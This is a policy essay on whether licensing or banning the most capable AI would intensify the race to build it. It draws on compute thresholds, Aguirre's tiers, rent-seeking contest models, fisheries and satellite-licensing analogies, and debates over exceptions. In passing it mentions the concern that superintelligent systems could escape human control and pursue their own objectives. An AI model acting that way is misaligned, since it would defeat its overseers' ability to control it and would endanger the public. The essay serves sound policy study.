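# Does licensing the most capable AI intensify the race to build it?

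## What a licensed or prohibited top tier means

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. A handful of companies build them by training neural networks on very large clusters of specialised chips. Since 2023, researchers, legislators and some of the companies' own leaders have proposed special rules for a top tier, meaning the most capable class of systems that a given scheme distinguishes. They fear that these systems could help someone make a biological weapon or could escape human control. Some propose licensing, which would require developers to get permission before building such systems. The permission would carry conditions, and a regulator could withdraw it. Others propose prohibition, which would ban everyone from building them, either permanently or until stated conditions are met.

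Frontier developers already compete hard with one another, and so do the governments behind them. So people dispute whether licensing the top tier would have the side effect of intensifying the race to build it.

If a treaty body lets approved projects build the strongest AI, approval brings lawful sales, access to chips and fewer rivals, on top of the technology itself. People who think licensing intensifies the race expect firms and states to spend heavily to win this extra value, the licence premium. Licence holders then have good reason to argue for higher limits and more permitted uses, and they can cite a public authority's approval when they do. A foreign government that stayed out of the treaty sees an officially approved programme to build the AI it worries about, and speeds up its own. A ban creates no licence premium, and investors have little reason to fund a product that nobody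 may sell. A government that can verify that its rival has stopped also loses its best reason to hurry.

Some supporters of a ban also doubt that licence conditions could work for the most capable AI. An essayist in the magazine Persuasion argues that superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, would pursue its own objectives outside human control. If that is right, a developer licensed to build it would lose control of it whatever conditions the licence set.

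The opposing case starts from the current race. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a world in which a sizable number of actors can build powerful AI, so how they build it matters enormously. A licence puts inspectors inside those projects and gives each developer something to lose. It can also slow all the developers together, so that none falls behind by being cautious. A ban closes the supervised projects but leaves developers' motives unchanged. They can then work just below the threshold (the measured line at which the stricter rule begins), improve whatever the threshold fails to measure, or move to a country that never signed. This shift from a restricted activity to a permitted or unmeasured one is called displacement.

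Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, quotes this line in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* and disagrees. Lifland wants an early pause to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, followed by a negotiated international slowdown. In *Frontier Overhangs*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson (2026) grants that the labs may be sincere about limiting their speed and adds that limits would be strategically useful to them. The head of a likely licence holder may therefore have a strategic reason to prefer supervision to prohibition, though this doesn't show that the preference is wrong.

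### Compute and thresholds

A regulator needs to know which systems belong to the top tier, ideally before anyone builds them. Most proposals rely on training compute, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at about 2×10^21 FLOP and GPT-4 at about 2×10^25, ten thousand times as much, and considers another increase of that size possible by 2030.

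Regulating capabilities would be more direct than regulating compute, as Belfield concedes. But governments often learn what a system can do only after its developer has trained or even released it, whereas a developer planning a training run knows roughly how much compute it will take. The chips are also physical, scarce and expensive, and many steps of their supply chain have only one to three companies. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) therefore treats a compute threshold as an "initial filter". More compute tends to bring more capability, and more capability can bring more risk, though neither link is guaranteed.

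People who favour regulating "the most powerful AI" can disagree by a factor of 100,000 about how much training compute qualifies. The EU's AI Act classes general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP as having "systemic risk". President Biden's 2023 executive order, since rescinded, required reports above 10^26, and California's vetoed bill SB 1047 would initially have used the same figure. Drafters of international agreements mostly go lower. Scholefield and colleagues found proposed thresholds of 10^21, 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, the lowest of which would have covered GPT-2, a text generator from 2019.

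They may also disagree about which way the line should move. Belfield expects it to rise with the frontier, so that it keeps covering only a few systems. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, would lower it over time, because better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. Lowering the line keeps equally dangerous systems covered, but as hardware gets cheaper, it also covers more and more people who are far behind the leading developers.

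### From an open licence to a permanent ban

At the permissive end, anyone who meets a standard gets a licence. Belfield describes how a government might introduce such licensing in steps. It would first require developers to give notice of a planned training run, later to submit a risk assessment, and eventually to wait for approval, as people who launch rockets or run certain high-risk biological experiments already must. Only developers who accept oversight may accumulate the chips that a frontier run needs. Scholefield and colleagues summarise a 2023 proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues in which companies that rent out computing power could refuse service to any firm without a licence.

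Scholefield and colleagues propose a similar plan, a conditional AI safety treaty. National AI safety institutes would set a compute threshold and revise it. Above it, developers would undergo evaluations during training and audits of their security and governance. If the institutes found the risk unacceptable, states would have to make the developer pause. The treaty is a borderline case of licensing in the strict sense, because it is more like a power to stop work than a duty to get permission first. But the institutes must also be convinced that the risk is acceptable, which makes it closer to a permission system. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and Scholefield and colleagues think it cannot be effective without the United States and China.

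A scheme could instead fix the number of licences. Few proposals do so explicitly; the closest is a variant of MAGIC with fewer than ten coordinated labs. Even without a fixed number, the cost of training may limit how many companies seek a licence, so one that is formally open to all might have only about six takers. Belfield thought regulators need to watch only five to ten of the world's biggest companies, and expected a single training run to cost billions of dollars and then tens of billions.

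In its main version, MAGIC is an exclusive licence that permits one project and bars all others. Hausenloy and colleagues propose a highly secure international facility that would be the only place in the world allowed to train models using more than a set amount of compute. Signatory states would require cloud companies to block larger runs elsewhere, and would deny advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. Researchers at the facility would begin with models no stronger than existing ones, try to make them provably safe, and only then add capability. If they could not prove safety, they would stop and wait. All signatories would share the benefits, which is the main reason to join for states that would otherwise lose the race.

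Other plans have a similar core. Scholefield and colleagues describe several with a second, higher threshold above which only an international lab may work, though their own treaty would not exempt such a lab from its rules. The philosopher William MacAskill has also proposed an international project. Belfield's version is a partnership between the US government, its allies and companies. Its exclusivity is more worrying because the main rival starts outside it and any agreement with adversaries comes last. An exclusive licence is a ban for everyone except the chosen project, so both camps in the dispute can claim it as evidence.

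A conditional ban has no chosen project. The best-known demand for one is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI. Its signatories, who number at least in the tens of thousands, want a ban on developing superintelligence to last until a broad consensus of scientists expects developers to build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports the work. The single-sentence text does not specify a compute threshold, an inspector or who would judge when the consensus is broad. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement, also a conditional ban, specifies much of what the statement leaves out.

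Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which includes a permanent ban, in September 2026. British legislators have a bill with the same aim, according to Perrigo (2026) in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, says that under the American bill no person or company could ever develop or deploy superintelligence, and the United States would seek agreements to stop it worldwide. Below the permanent ban, advanced AI development would pause only until a new federal department had issued safety rules. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Even the strictest design proposed so far therefore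 contains a licensed tier. The permanent ban is also imprecisely defined. It covers any system that "exceeds human cognitive ability", a phrase that gives no numerical threshold, or that could plan and carry out humanity's disempowerment.

### Aguirre's tiers and caps

Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, has made the most explicit proposal to combine licences with a ban. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) separates what states should manage from what they should prohibit. Aguirre accepts gray areas in the managed category if the institutions are good, but argues that a prohibition needs lines as crisp as possible because rivals must be able to check each other. He therefore bases the prohibited tier on a calculation and the licensed tiers on a judgement about three properties: autonomy (acting over many steps without much oversight), generality (a wide range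 of tasks) and intelligence (matching human experts). The table follows Aguirre's *Appendixes* (2025). A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risks stay below an agreed level.

| Tier | Systems | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; possibly a safety case |
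| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing bounded risk, plus requirements such as a kill switch that nobody can remove |
| RT-4 | Any model that also exceeds 10^27 FLOP in training or 10^20 FLOP per second in operation | Prohibited until states agree to lift the cap | Prohibited until states agree to lift the cap |

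A system running at the full permitted speed would reach the training cap of 10^27 operations in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. Aguirre equates 10^18 FLOP per second with roughly 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so the operating cap is equivalent to roughly 100,000 chips. The training total also includes fine-tuning, data preparation and, if a small model learned from a larger model's outputs, the larger model's training.

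The cap in Aguirre's chapter *How to not build AGI* (2025) is 10^27 FLOP, more than anyone had yet used for a single system. Aguirre admits that such a number could become outdated. In image recognition, the compute needed for a given performance has fallen about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, after three years 10^27 FLOP would achieve what took about 1.6×10^28 at the start. In practice, the number has become outdated faster than that. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. Aguirre's fuller accounting might give higher totals, but a cap of 10^27 would probably still have left much of the 2026 frontier in the licensed tiers. An international agency could lower the cap in response, or raise it if developers could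 offer something like provable guarantees of safety.

Aguirre's ban also depends on what other countries do, which bears directly on racing. The US government would first ask companies to stop any run above the cap, while telling other countries that the American pause may end if they refuse to take similar steps. The top tier can therefore reopen if a rival refuses, as well as if a system is proven safe.

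Licensing and prohibition are less distinct than their names suggest. RT-3 requires a guarantee of bounded risk, but Britain's AI Safety Institute said in 2024, in a passage that Scholefield and colleagues cite, that evaluations could not certify a system as safe. If nobody can meet the standard, RT-3 is in effect a ban. A conditional ban may also become a licence once its conditions are met, and developers who expect that to happen soon will prepare for it. The chance of getting permission and the likely date therefore predict developers' behaviour better than whether the law is called a licence or a ban.

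### How anyone could tell that a race has sped up

Racing here means speeding up, spending more or cutting safety work because a rival might build the most capable AI first. A company that doubles its chip orders to serve more customers is growing, not racing. An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, explains that governments might race even when they fully understand the danger, because the winner keeps the whole prize while everybody shares the risk of catastrophe.

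Motives are hard to observe, so they have to be inferred from indirect evidence. The most visible evidence is spending. Investment in AI was already running at hundreds of billions of dollars a year when Aguirre wrote in March 2025, but that total includes both spending driven by fear of rivals and spending to meet ordinary demand. Meeting licence conditions also adds to spending. The number of developers is easy to count but can mislead, because a scheme that cuts it from twenty to four has not slowed the race if the remaining four spend more and do less checking.

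The interval between model releases is a rough measure of the pace of development. It misleads when the rule applies at release, because a company waiting for approval of one model may already be training the next. A measurement from inside the labs, such as pretraining loss, would help. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before any later training, and lower is better. OpenAI and Anthropic both published their loss curves over time in late 2026, and both curves fall. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that labs adopt "common limits" based partly on this measure, and cross each limit only once their ability to understand and monitor their models had reached a set milestone. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, likes loss as a research tool but points out that it misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and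 solve science problems. A lab could therefore keep racing through reinforcement learning while its pretraining loss stayed the same.

Skipped safety work is the most important sign of a race and the hardest to find, because companies don't publish lists of the tests they decided not to run. As a substitute, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies regularly disclose how they divide their compute and that an independent auditor check the figures. In the paper's hypothetical example, a company uses 64% of its compute for research to make models more capable and 4% for all other research. A single disclosure would prove little, but a series would let a regulator see whether the share for other research shrinks whenever a competitor announces something impressive.

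All of these measures can build on earlier efforts. In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for "pacing". *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when AI above a given capability level arrives. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) describes it as choosing the speed of progress, whereas a pause halts progress. In September world leaders at the United Nations called for restraint in the race to superintelligence, and *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) welcomed the calls while pressing for practical solutions.

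A race is already under way, so the question is how much each rule would add to it or reduce it. "Licensing intensifies the race" can mean either that licensing makes the race worse than it would be with no special rule, or that it leaves more racing than a ban would. Someone could accept only the second claim, believing that licences would calm the present race considerably but that a ban would calm it more. The comparison with a ban also depends on whether we mean the ban in the treaty text or the one that inspectors could actually enforce.

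### Where the competition goes

A rule can also reduce competition at one stage and increase it at another. Competition for licences to enter the top tier should be fiercest when they are few, valuable and about to run out, and mild when anyone who meets the standard can get one at any time. A permanent ban removes this competition altogether if people believe it will last. If a ban is conditional and expected to end, developers may still compete by stockpiling chips and partly completing designs in advance.

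Competition among licence holders depends on what the conditions control. If a regulator checks only safety at release, holders can keep racing to train. If it limits the speed of training, each holder can be careful without falling behind, because the others are slowed too. An exclusive licence has no rival holders, but rivalry could move inside the project, where member states would have good reason to fight over whose scientists work there and how the benefits are split. Hausenloy and colleagues recognise part of this difficulty when they note that a broadly international staff makes the facility fairer but harder to keep secure.

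Competition outside the scheme includes states that refuse to sign, secret projects, and lawful work just under the line. Every design faces it, even the open licence, since a developer who dislikes the conditions can leave. The problem is greatest for a ban, which gives a willing developer no lawful route. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for a ban in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they acknowledge the problem in its online supplement, *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*. They write that some nations might be reckless enough to proceed, so a treaty would need real monitoring and strict enforcement to make evasion difficult and costly. MAGIC would need similar monitoring and enforcement, because every excluded state would have reason to wonder what the people inside its one licensed facility were about to achieve.

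## How a scarce licence becomes a prize

When a government limits how many people may do something profitable, permission to do it becomes valuable. Economists call that value a rent, and the effort to capture it rent seeking. The licence premium on frontier AI would be a rent, so older work on import licences and monopolies can help predict what developers would do to get a licence.

In *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974), the economist Anne Krueger described a system in India that allocated licences for imported parts in proportion to each firm's factory capacity. An owner whose machines already stood idle for lack of parts could still profit by adding more, because extra capacity brought extra licences. If every owner expanded and the total number of licences didn't rise, they could all end up with the same shares as before and extra capacity they couldn't use.

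Krueger estimated that rents from Indian controls of all kinds came to 14.6 billion rupees in 1964, or 7.3% of national income, with import licences accounting for about 10.3 billion of that. For Turkey in 1968, Krueger took a sample of imports that cost 547 million lira on arrival, added duties, landing charges and a 50% wholesale markup, and compared the total with actual wholesale prices. The goods sold for 1,404 million lira more than that total, and Krueger took the difference as the value of the licences. Scaled up to all imports, it implied rents of about 15% of Turkey's national product. Krueger had no direct measure of what people spent competing for the licences, and argued only that it would be surprising if nobody competed for prizes that large.

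The legal scholar Richard Posner (1974), in *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation*, went further and assumed that competition uses up the whole prize. Firms keep spending to win a monopoly until the last dollar adds only a dollar of expected value, so on average they gain nothing. Posner credits the basic idea to a 1967 paper by Gordon Tullock, which compared monopoly with theft. A theft only moves wealth from one person to another, but the chance to steal draws some people into stealing and leads others to pay for protection. Posner also expected monopoly prices to be higher in regulated industries than in manufacturing, because an agency can keep competitors out more reliably than a secret cartel can. George Stigler, quoted in the Minneapolis Fed's *The Costs of Monopoly*, predicted that if a state gave away monopolies there would be "a strong competition in the political area for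 these plums".

Economists object to rent seeking because it produces nothing useful, as with the idle Indian factories, but people who fear an AI race should worry more about spending that does produce something. A developer who hires lobbyists to win a licence wastes money, but one who buys chips and trains a stronger model to win it brings dangerous systems closer. Posner mentions an old complaint that patents draw extra resources into invention by promising a monopoly. A licence that goes to whoever has the most advanced model would have the same effect on AI research. The effect of licensing on the race therefore depends on what a developer has to do to win the licence, as well as on how much the licence is worth.

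### How much the rivals spend

Tullock published a model of such contests in 1980. In its simplest version, a rival that spends x when all the rivals together spend X wins with probability x/X, like someone who holds x of the X tickets in a lottery. If winning is worth V more than losing, the rival's expected gain from competing is V·x/X − x. The rival gains by spending more until one more unit of money adds only one unit of expected winnings, which happens when V(X − x)/X² = 1. With n equal rivals, X = nx, so each spends V(n − 1)/n² and together they spend V(n − 1)/n.

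The numbers in the following table are purely illustrative.

| Case | Rivals | V | Each spends | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms compete and no licence exists | 2 | 100 | 25 | 50 |
| An exclusive licence makes winning more valuable and attracts two more rivals | 4 | 150 | 28.1 | 112.5 |
| Four rivals compete to host one project whose benefits all of them share | 4 | 40 | 7.5 | 30 |

An unlimited licence doesn't appear in the table because it creates no contest for places. The two original firms would still compete over the technology itself and spend 50, minus any spending the licence conditions prevented.

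Total spending more than doubles under the exclusive licence. Raising the prize V to 150 with only two rivals gives a total of 75, and so does adding two rivals while V stays at 100. Together, the two changes raise spending by more than the sum of their separate effects, because the newcomers also compete for the larger prize.

Sharing has the opposite effect because V is the difference between what the winner and a loser receive. Suppose the exclusive project is still worth 150 in total, but the winner keeps 67.5 and each of the three losers receives 27.5. The winner is then only 40 better off than a loser, so nobody has reason to spend much on winning. This is the logic behind the benefit-sharing in MAGIC, the proposal for a single international AI facility. It works only if the losers believe they will get their share. Revenue and medicines are easy enough to divide, but I doubt any state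 would count on a rival to share a military advantage.

Whether total spending is a good measure of the danger depends on what the danger is. In the table, the exclusive licence raises each firm's spending only from 25 to about 28, and most of the increase in the total comes from the newcomers. If the main danger is that some project will build something uncontrollable, the leading project matters most. A contest for an exclusive licence between two firms would then be worse than one between four, because each of the two would spend 37.5. If the main danger is that many careless projects exist at once, the total is the better measure.

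The formula also helps explain why Posner's assumption was too strong for a small industry. Two rivals together spend half the prize, five spend 80% and ten spend 90%. Cornes and Hartley (2001), in *Asymmetric Contests with General Technologies*, proved that total spending in large contests approaches the full value of the prize even if the contestants differ, provided that extra spending has diminishing returns and the return on the first unit is finite. If regulators need to watch five to ten companies, as Belfield estimates, frontier AI would be fairly near that limit.

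Real contests may attract more entrants than the model predicts. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025) cites experiments in which overconfident people were more likely to choose competitive settings, and founders of AI companies are generally not cautious. But the model treats rivals as equals, and a small developer who sees no realistic chance against a much larger one may not enter.

### What each way of handing out places rewards

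Suppose a treaty body has decided to issue four licences. It must still choose who gets them, and developers will adapt to whatever rule they expect it to use.

Granting licences first come, first served rewards speed. If an application is just a form, the licensing body will receive many from people with no serious plans. If applicants must show a finished design and a data centre to run it in, the rule rewards whoever builds them soonest, which is close to a pure race. A lottery among qualified applicants would remove the advantage of being early, but governments are unlikely to let chance decide who builds such a powerful technology.

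Grandfathering gives the places to existing leaders. This avoids an open contest when the places are allocated, but it can cause a rush beforehand. If the list will include every company that has completed a training run of a certain size by next December, a company just below that size has a strong reason to start a run this summer. It may not need the model, just as the Indian factory owners didn't need their extra machines. The remedy is to choose a qualifying date that has already passed when the rule first becomes public, so that companies can't rush to meet it. But treaty negotiations usually take years, and developers can guess what the diplomats will count. They may also expect a second list, which would prolong the rush.

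An auction gives the licence to whoever will pay the most. Its great advantage is that the winning bid goes to a public treasury instead of into chips or lobbying, so rivals can compete fiercely for the licence without speeding up any research. In theory, a payment that the winner can't recover shouldn't affect what it does next, but a company that borrowed billions to pay for a licence has lenders who expect revenue soon. Auctions make more sense within a country than between countries. It is hard to imagine China accepting exclusion from the top tier because the United States had bid more, or the reverse.

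Awarding licences on merit rewards whatever the judges measure. If they look for the most capable developer, developers will race to build more capable AI to win the licence. If they look for the best security, the most thorough testing or a record of reporting accidents, the same premium will reward safety work. This is the most attractive option if the judges can measure safety properly. If they can't, applicants will try to influence the judges instead. Where officials had discretion over import licences, Krueger found that firms could improve their chances by moving to the capital, offering bribes, hiring officials' relatives or giving the officials jobs when they retired. People also competed to become officials, and got more education than they otherwise would have to improve their chances.

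Krueger describes another rule, which gives each application an equal share of a fixed amount. Importers of consumer goods received licences this way, so too many small wholesalers entered the business and each worked below an efficient scale. A regulator who divided a fixed budget of training compute among all applicants would probably also get many undersized projects. Small scale is wasteful in wholesaling but might be an advantage in AI, because no single project would have enough compute for a very large run. However, inspectors would have many more sites to visit, and the applicants would be tempted to merge.

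With fixed national shares, a country can't increase its allowance by moving faster or lose any of it to a country that does. Countries compete instead in the negotiations that set the shares, where a state with more chips and better models will claim a bigger one, so a state that expects such talks has a reason to build up first. Making the shares permanent, or changing them by a formula unrelated to current strength, would weaken that motive, but a review every five years based on each country's current capacity would revive it. Companies within each country would also compete to use the national share, and any of the rules above could govern that contest.

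### Shares of the catch

Fisheries offer a good test of whether fixed shares calm a race. To protect a fish stock, a regulator can limit the total catch and close the season when the fleet reaches the limit. No crew owns any fish until it lands them, so each crew tries to catch as much as it can before the others do, as whaling fleets did under a shared quota. Owners buy bigger boats and stronger engines, crews go out in dangerous weather, and the whole catch reaches the market at once. The economist Francis Christy suggested an alternative more than 40 years before the study below. Under this system, called catch shares, the regulator divides the total among individual fishers, who can catch their shares whenever they like.

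Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith (2017), in *Catch shares slow the race to fish*, matched 39 American fisheries that had adopted catch shares with similar ones that had not, and used monthly catch data to see whether fishing had spread over more of the year. On average it had. The comparison group makes this better evidence than a before-and-after study, but nobody assigned catch shares at random, and matching can't rule out every difference between the two groups. A later essay by the same researchers, *Slowing the race to fish*, points out that a limit on the industry's total catch leaves the incentive to race in place and can make the racing worse.

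There were exceptions. Some fisheries showed little change because earlier regulations had already lengthened their seasons. In a few others, the season became significantly shorter, which surprised Birkenbach and colleagues. These were mostly fisheries for lower-value products in places where boats catch several species. Kaczan suggested that crews may rush to catch the minor species so they have time to fish more carefully for the valuable ones.

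An AI regulator could likewise set one shared limit or give each developer its own. Under a worldwide limit on top-tier training, open to whoever uses it first, each developer would try to start its runs before the others used up the total, as with the shared fishing quota. A developer with its own annual allowance of compute could wait three months to finish its safety tests without losing any permission to train. The fisheries study gives some reason to think that individual allowances would reduce the rush for permission. They might also encourage developers to hurry with whatever the allowances didn't cover, such as smaller models or better algorithms.

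A fish sells for much the same price even if another boat landed its catch last week, apart from any effect of the extra supply. But a frontier model loses much of its value when a competitor has released a better one, and a government may care about being first for military reasons. Even if individual allowances stop developers from racing for permission, they can't keep them from competing to make the best use of it. That would require allowances small enough, or other conditions strict enough, to hold all developers back together.

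### A queue for orbits

Satellite operators have competed for years under something close to first come, first served. Satellites need radio frequencies to communicate, and governments file plans on behalf of their operators with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. Later applicants for the same orbits and frequencies must coordinate with earlier ones, even those that have launched nothing (Forrester, 2026, *China files for 244,000 satellites with ITU*). A filing isn't final permission to operate, because networks must still pass a technical review and meet launch deadlines (Cheng and Ma, 2026, *Satellite industry set for rapid expansion*). But an early place in the queue is useful, and a government can get one without owning a rocket.

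Falle, Wright and colleagues, in *One million (paper) satellites*, counted the filings for constellations of ten or more satellites from 2017 to 2022 and tried to exclude duplicates. They found more than 300 constellations with over a million satellites in total, more than 115 times the number then working in orbit. The largest filing, Cinnamon-937, came from Rwanda and covered 337,320 satellites. Falle and colleagues think many of the million will never fly, because some projects will run out of money and other applicants may have filed for more than they needed, whether to impress investors, sell the rights or hold frequencies for later. In the 1980s and 1990s, a company acting for Tonga had already filed for orbital positions and leased them to foreign operators.

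The ITU's member states responded in 2019 with deployment milestones, partly to stop operators from hoarding frequencies. An operator normally has seven years to start using its frequencies. After that period ends, it must deploy 10% of its constellation within two years, 50% within five and all of it within seven (ITU, 2019). Hill, in *Weekly Wrap*, a column for the telecoms publication PolicyTracker, therefore calculates that an applicant could tie up frequencies for as long as 14 years.

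Operators kept filing after the milestones were in place, and Falle and colleagues found that these later filings account for more than 900,000 of their million satellites. Hill reports that at the end of 2025 China filed for about 203,000 satellites, including two constellations of 96,714 each. The applications for those two went in one day before the institute behind them was registered. By June 2026 Forrester put the Chinese total at 244,000, compared with an estimated 1,300 to 1,900 Chinese-made satellites in orbit. National regulators have queues too. In July 2026 SpaceX asked the American regulator for permission to launch 100,000 more satellites (Jewett, 2026, *SpaceX Files for 100,000-Satellite Gen-3 Constellation*).

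The milestones may still have had some effect. Launches became cheaper in the same years, and SpaceX's Starlink showed that very large constellations could work, so there might have been even more filings without the new rule. Falle and colleagues had no comparison group like the one in the fisheries study. The safest conclusion is that a deadline many years away doesn't discourage people from making claims that cost little to file.

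The ITU's status table from April 2025 shows decisions on the first milestone, 10% deployment, for twelve entries. Seven had met it and five had missed it. Several of the seven had barely passed. The table lists 442 satellites deployed out of 4,408 for a Norwegian filing, and 279 out of 2,692 for a British one. The operators may have reported only enough satellites to pass, rather than their whole fleets. Operators can also ask for more time. A 2026 agenda of the ITU's Radio Regulations Board includes a Canadian request for a further extension of the first milestone for the MULTUS constellation, which had one of its 80 satellites deployed in the April 2025 table.

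For AI, milestones would be more worrying if they worked than if they failed. An operator subject to milestones must build quickly or lose its place. That is sensible for satellites, because the ITU wants operators to use the frequencies they have reserved. Amazon's American licence for its Kuiper constellation required the company to have half of the satellites in orbit by July 2026 or lose some of its rights. A similar condition on a licence to train the most capable AI would prevent companies from holding licences without using them, but it would also require the holders to race.

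An AI regulator could discourage speculative applications in other ways. Falle and colleagues suggest higher fees for large satellite filings, limits on their size, and bonds that operators get back after removing their satellites from orbit. An AI developer could post a large bond that it would lose for breaking the safety conditions, but not for developing its model slowly. The regulator could also let unused licences expire without setting a deadline for training, for instance by ending them if the holder stopped paying the fee. Some of these measures would need international backing, and ITU members rejected earlier proposals to use fees explicitly to deter excessive filing.

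The satellite record also suggests a weakness in national shares. Norway, Germany and the United States all filed on behalf of SpaceX, and Britain, France and Mexico did so for OneWeb. Falle and colleagues warn that companies could choose countries with low fees and little scrutiny, as shipowners do with flags of convenience. If every signatory to an AI treaty received one licence, a country with no AI industry could let a foreign company use its licence. A worldwide limit on each company and its affiliates would be harder to avoid than a limit only on each country.

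### Protection for incumbents

Critics of AI licensing often raise another objection, that the existing leaders would win the licences and keep everyone else out. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, argue in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that licensing would make the industry more concentrated. Thousands of applications might then depend on a few models and share their security flaws, and a handful of companies would have great influence over what people read and believe. Kapoor and Narayanan see the companies' lobbying for licences as regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. Licensed companies could dismiss their critics as outsiders who don't understand the technology.

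Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, makes a similar argument from experience. The commission oversees more than three million American licences to use the airwaves. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), Wheeler recalls that broadcasting licences originally came with duties to promote competition, fairness and a diversity of voices. Over the years the industry got these duties weakened or removed, while the licences kept their value. Wheeler calls such a licence a "golden ticket", and points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked Congress for a licensing agency. Altman may have asked out of real concern about the risks, but it also matters that OpenAI was almost certain to qualify.

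I find this objection persuasive as a warning about concentrated power, but weaker as an argument about racing. Rivals spend heavily on a prize only if they think they can win it. If the incumbents are sure to keep their licences, outsiders have little reason to compete and the incumbents don't need to spend much to defend their places. The race happens before the list of licence holders closes, and again whenever the licences come up for renewal. A regulator must therefore choose between secure licences, which leave the incumbents powerful but with little reason to race, and frequent renewals, which keep the incumbents under pressure but give everyone a reason to prepare for the next round. An open licence avoids this choice, but only if companies other than the giants can afford to meet the standard.

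Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that licensing would be unenforceable, because training keeps getting cheaper. This seems to conflict with the claim that a licence would enrich its holders, because permission isn't worth much if anyone can build an equivalent model without it. The two claims are compatible only if licensing stops law-abiding start-ups but not people who ignore the law, or if it works for a few years and then fails. Both are possible. In the second case, a licence would be worth most at the start and lose value as the technology spread.

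Defenders of licensing reply more generally that frontier AI is already an enormous prize. Companies and governments want the revenue, scientific results and military advantages with or without a licensing scheme, so only the extra value a licence adds counts against licensing.

In the illustrative example, V was 150 under the exclusive licence, but 100 of that was the value of the technology, so the licence premium was 50. If four rivals would have competed anyway, they would have spent 75 in total without a licence and 112.5 with one, so licensing is responsible for 37.5. It is responsible for the full increase of 62.5 over the original two-firm race only if the licence attracted the two extra rivals. Showing that licensing intensifies the race therefore requires evidence about who would have entered without it, not just a long list of applicants.

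The premium can also be small or negative. Inspections, security requirements and delays cost money, and if anyone who accepts them can get a licence, the holder gains no protection from competitors. A high premium is also useful to a regulator, who can threaten to take a valuable licence away.

Licensing can reduce total spending even while it raises the premium, if it removes enough rivals. Suppose that without licensing, ten equal firms would compete for a prize of 100 and spend 90 in total. A regulator then gives permanent licences to two of them, using a qualifying date that nobody could have anticipated, and the lack of other competitors raises the prize to 150. The two firms spend 75 in total, and licensing would increase total spending only if it raised the prize above 180. But each of the two now spends 37.5 instead of 9. Unless the licence conditions limit what they can do with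 the money, the regulator has replaced ten projects with two that are each about four times as large.

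## How permission gains legitimacy and a permitted tier grows

The contest for licences should die down once all of them are taken and the holders feel secure. Critics of licensing think permission would still keep the race going, because it changes what governments regard as acceptable. When a treaty body licenses a project to build the most capable AI, it concedes that the work is tolerable if the right developer does it. Governments without a licence then ask why they shouldn't do it too. Nobody can tell them that decent countries don't do this work, because a respectable project is doing it with official approval. A taboo, a shared sense that an activity is off limits to everyone, therefore has little chance to form.

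Critics also expect the licensed work to grow. They expect license holders to ask for higher limits and new states to ask for places, with whatever the treaty body grants becoming the baseline for the next request. Either problem could occur without the other: other countries might imitate a scheme whose own projects stay small, or a scheme's members might build ever larger systems while its membership stays fixed. The history of the nuclear order, which has accepted a few states' possession of the bomb for more than half a century, is relevant to both problems.

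### The case against any exception

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted an international treaty that would ban AI systems above an agreed compute threshold. An earlier policy paper had suggested exempting MAGIC, the single international AI facility, but the draft treaty does not include that exemption. One commenter on the draft argued strongly against adding it.

The argument is a dilemma. If the threshold is so low that exceeding it is certainly safe, countries will want to exceed it for important projects of their own and will resent a rule that lets only one laboratory do so. If the threshold is high enough that nobody can be sure, the international laboratory can't be sure either. The cap exists because nobody knows how to build such AI safely, and a system that escapes control is equally dangerous whoever built it. The reader thought people could accept a rule with "zero exceptions",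 even for national security or a cure for cancer, if breaking it might kill everyone, but would not accept a danger reserved for a "more responsible group".

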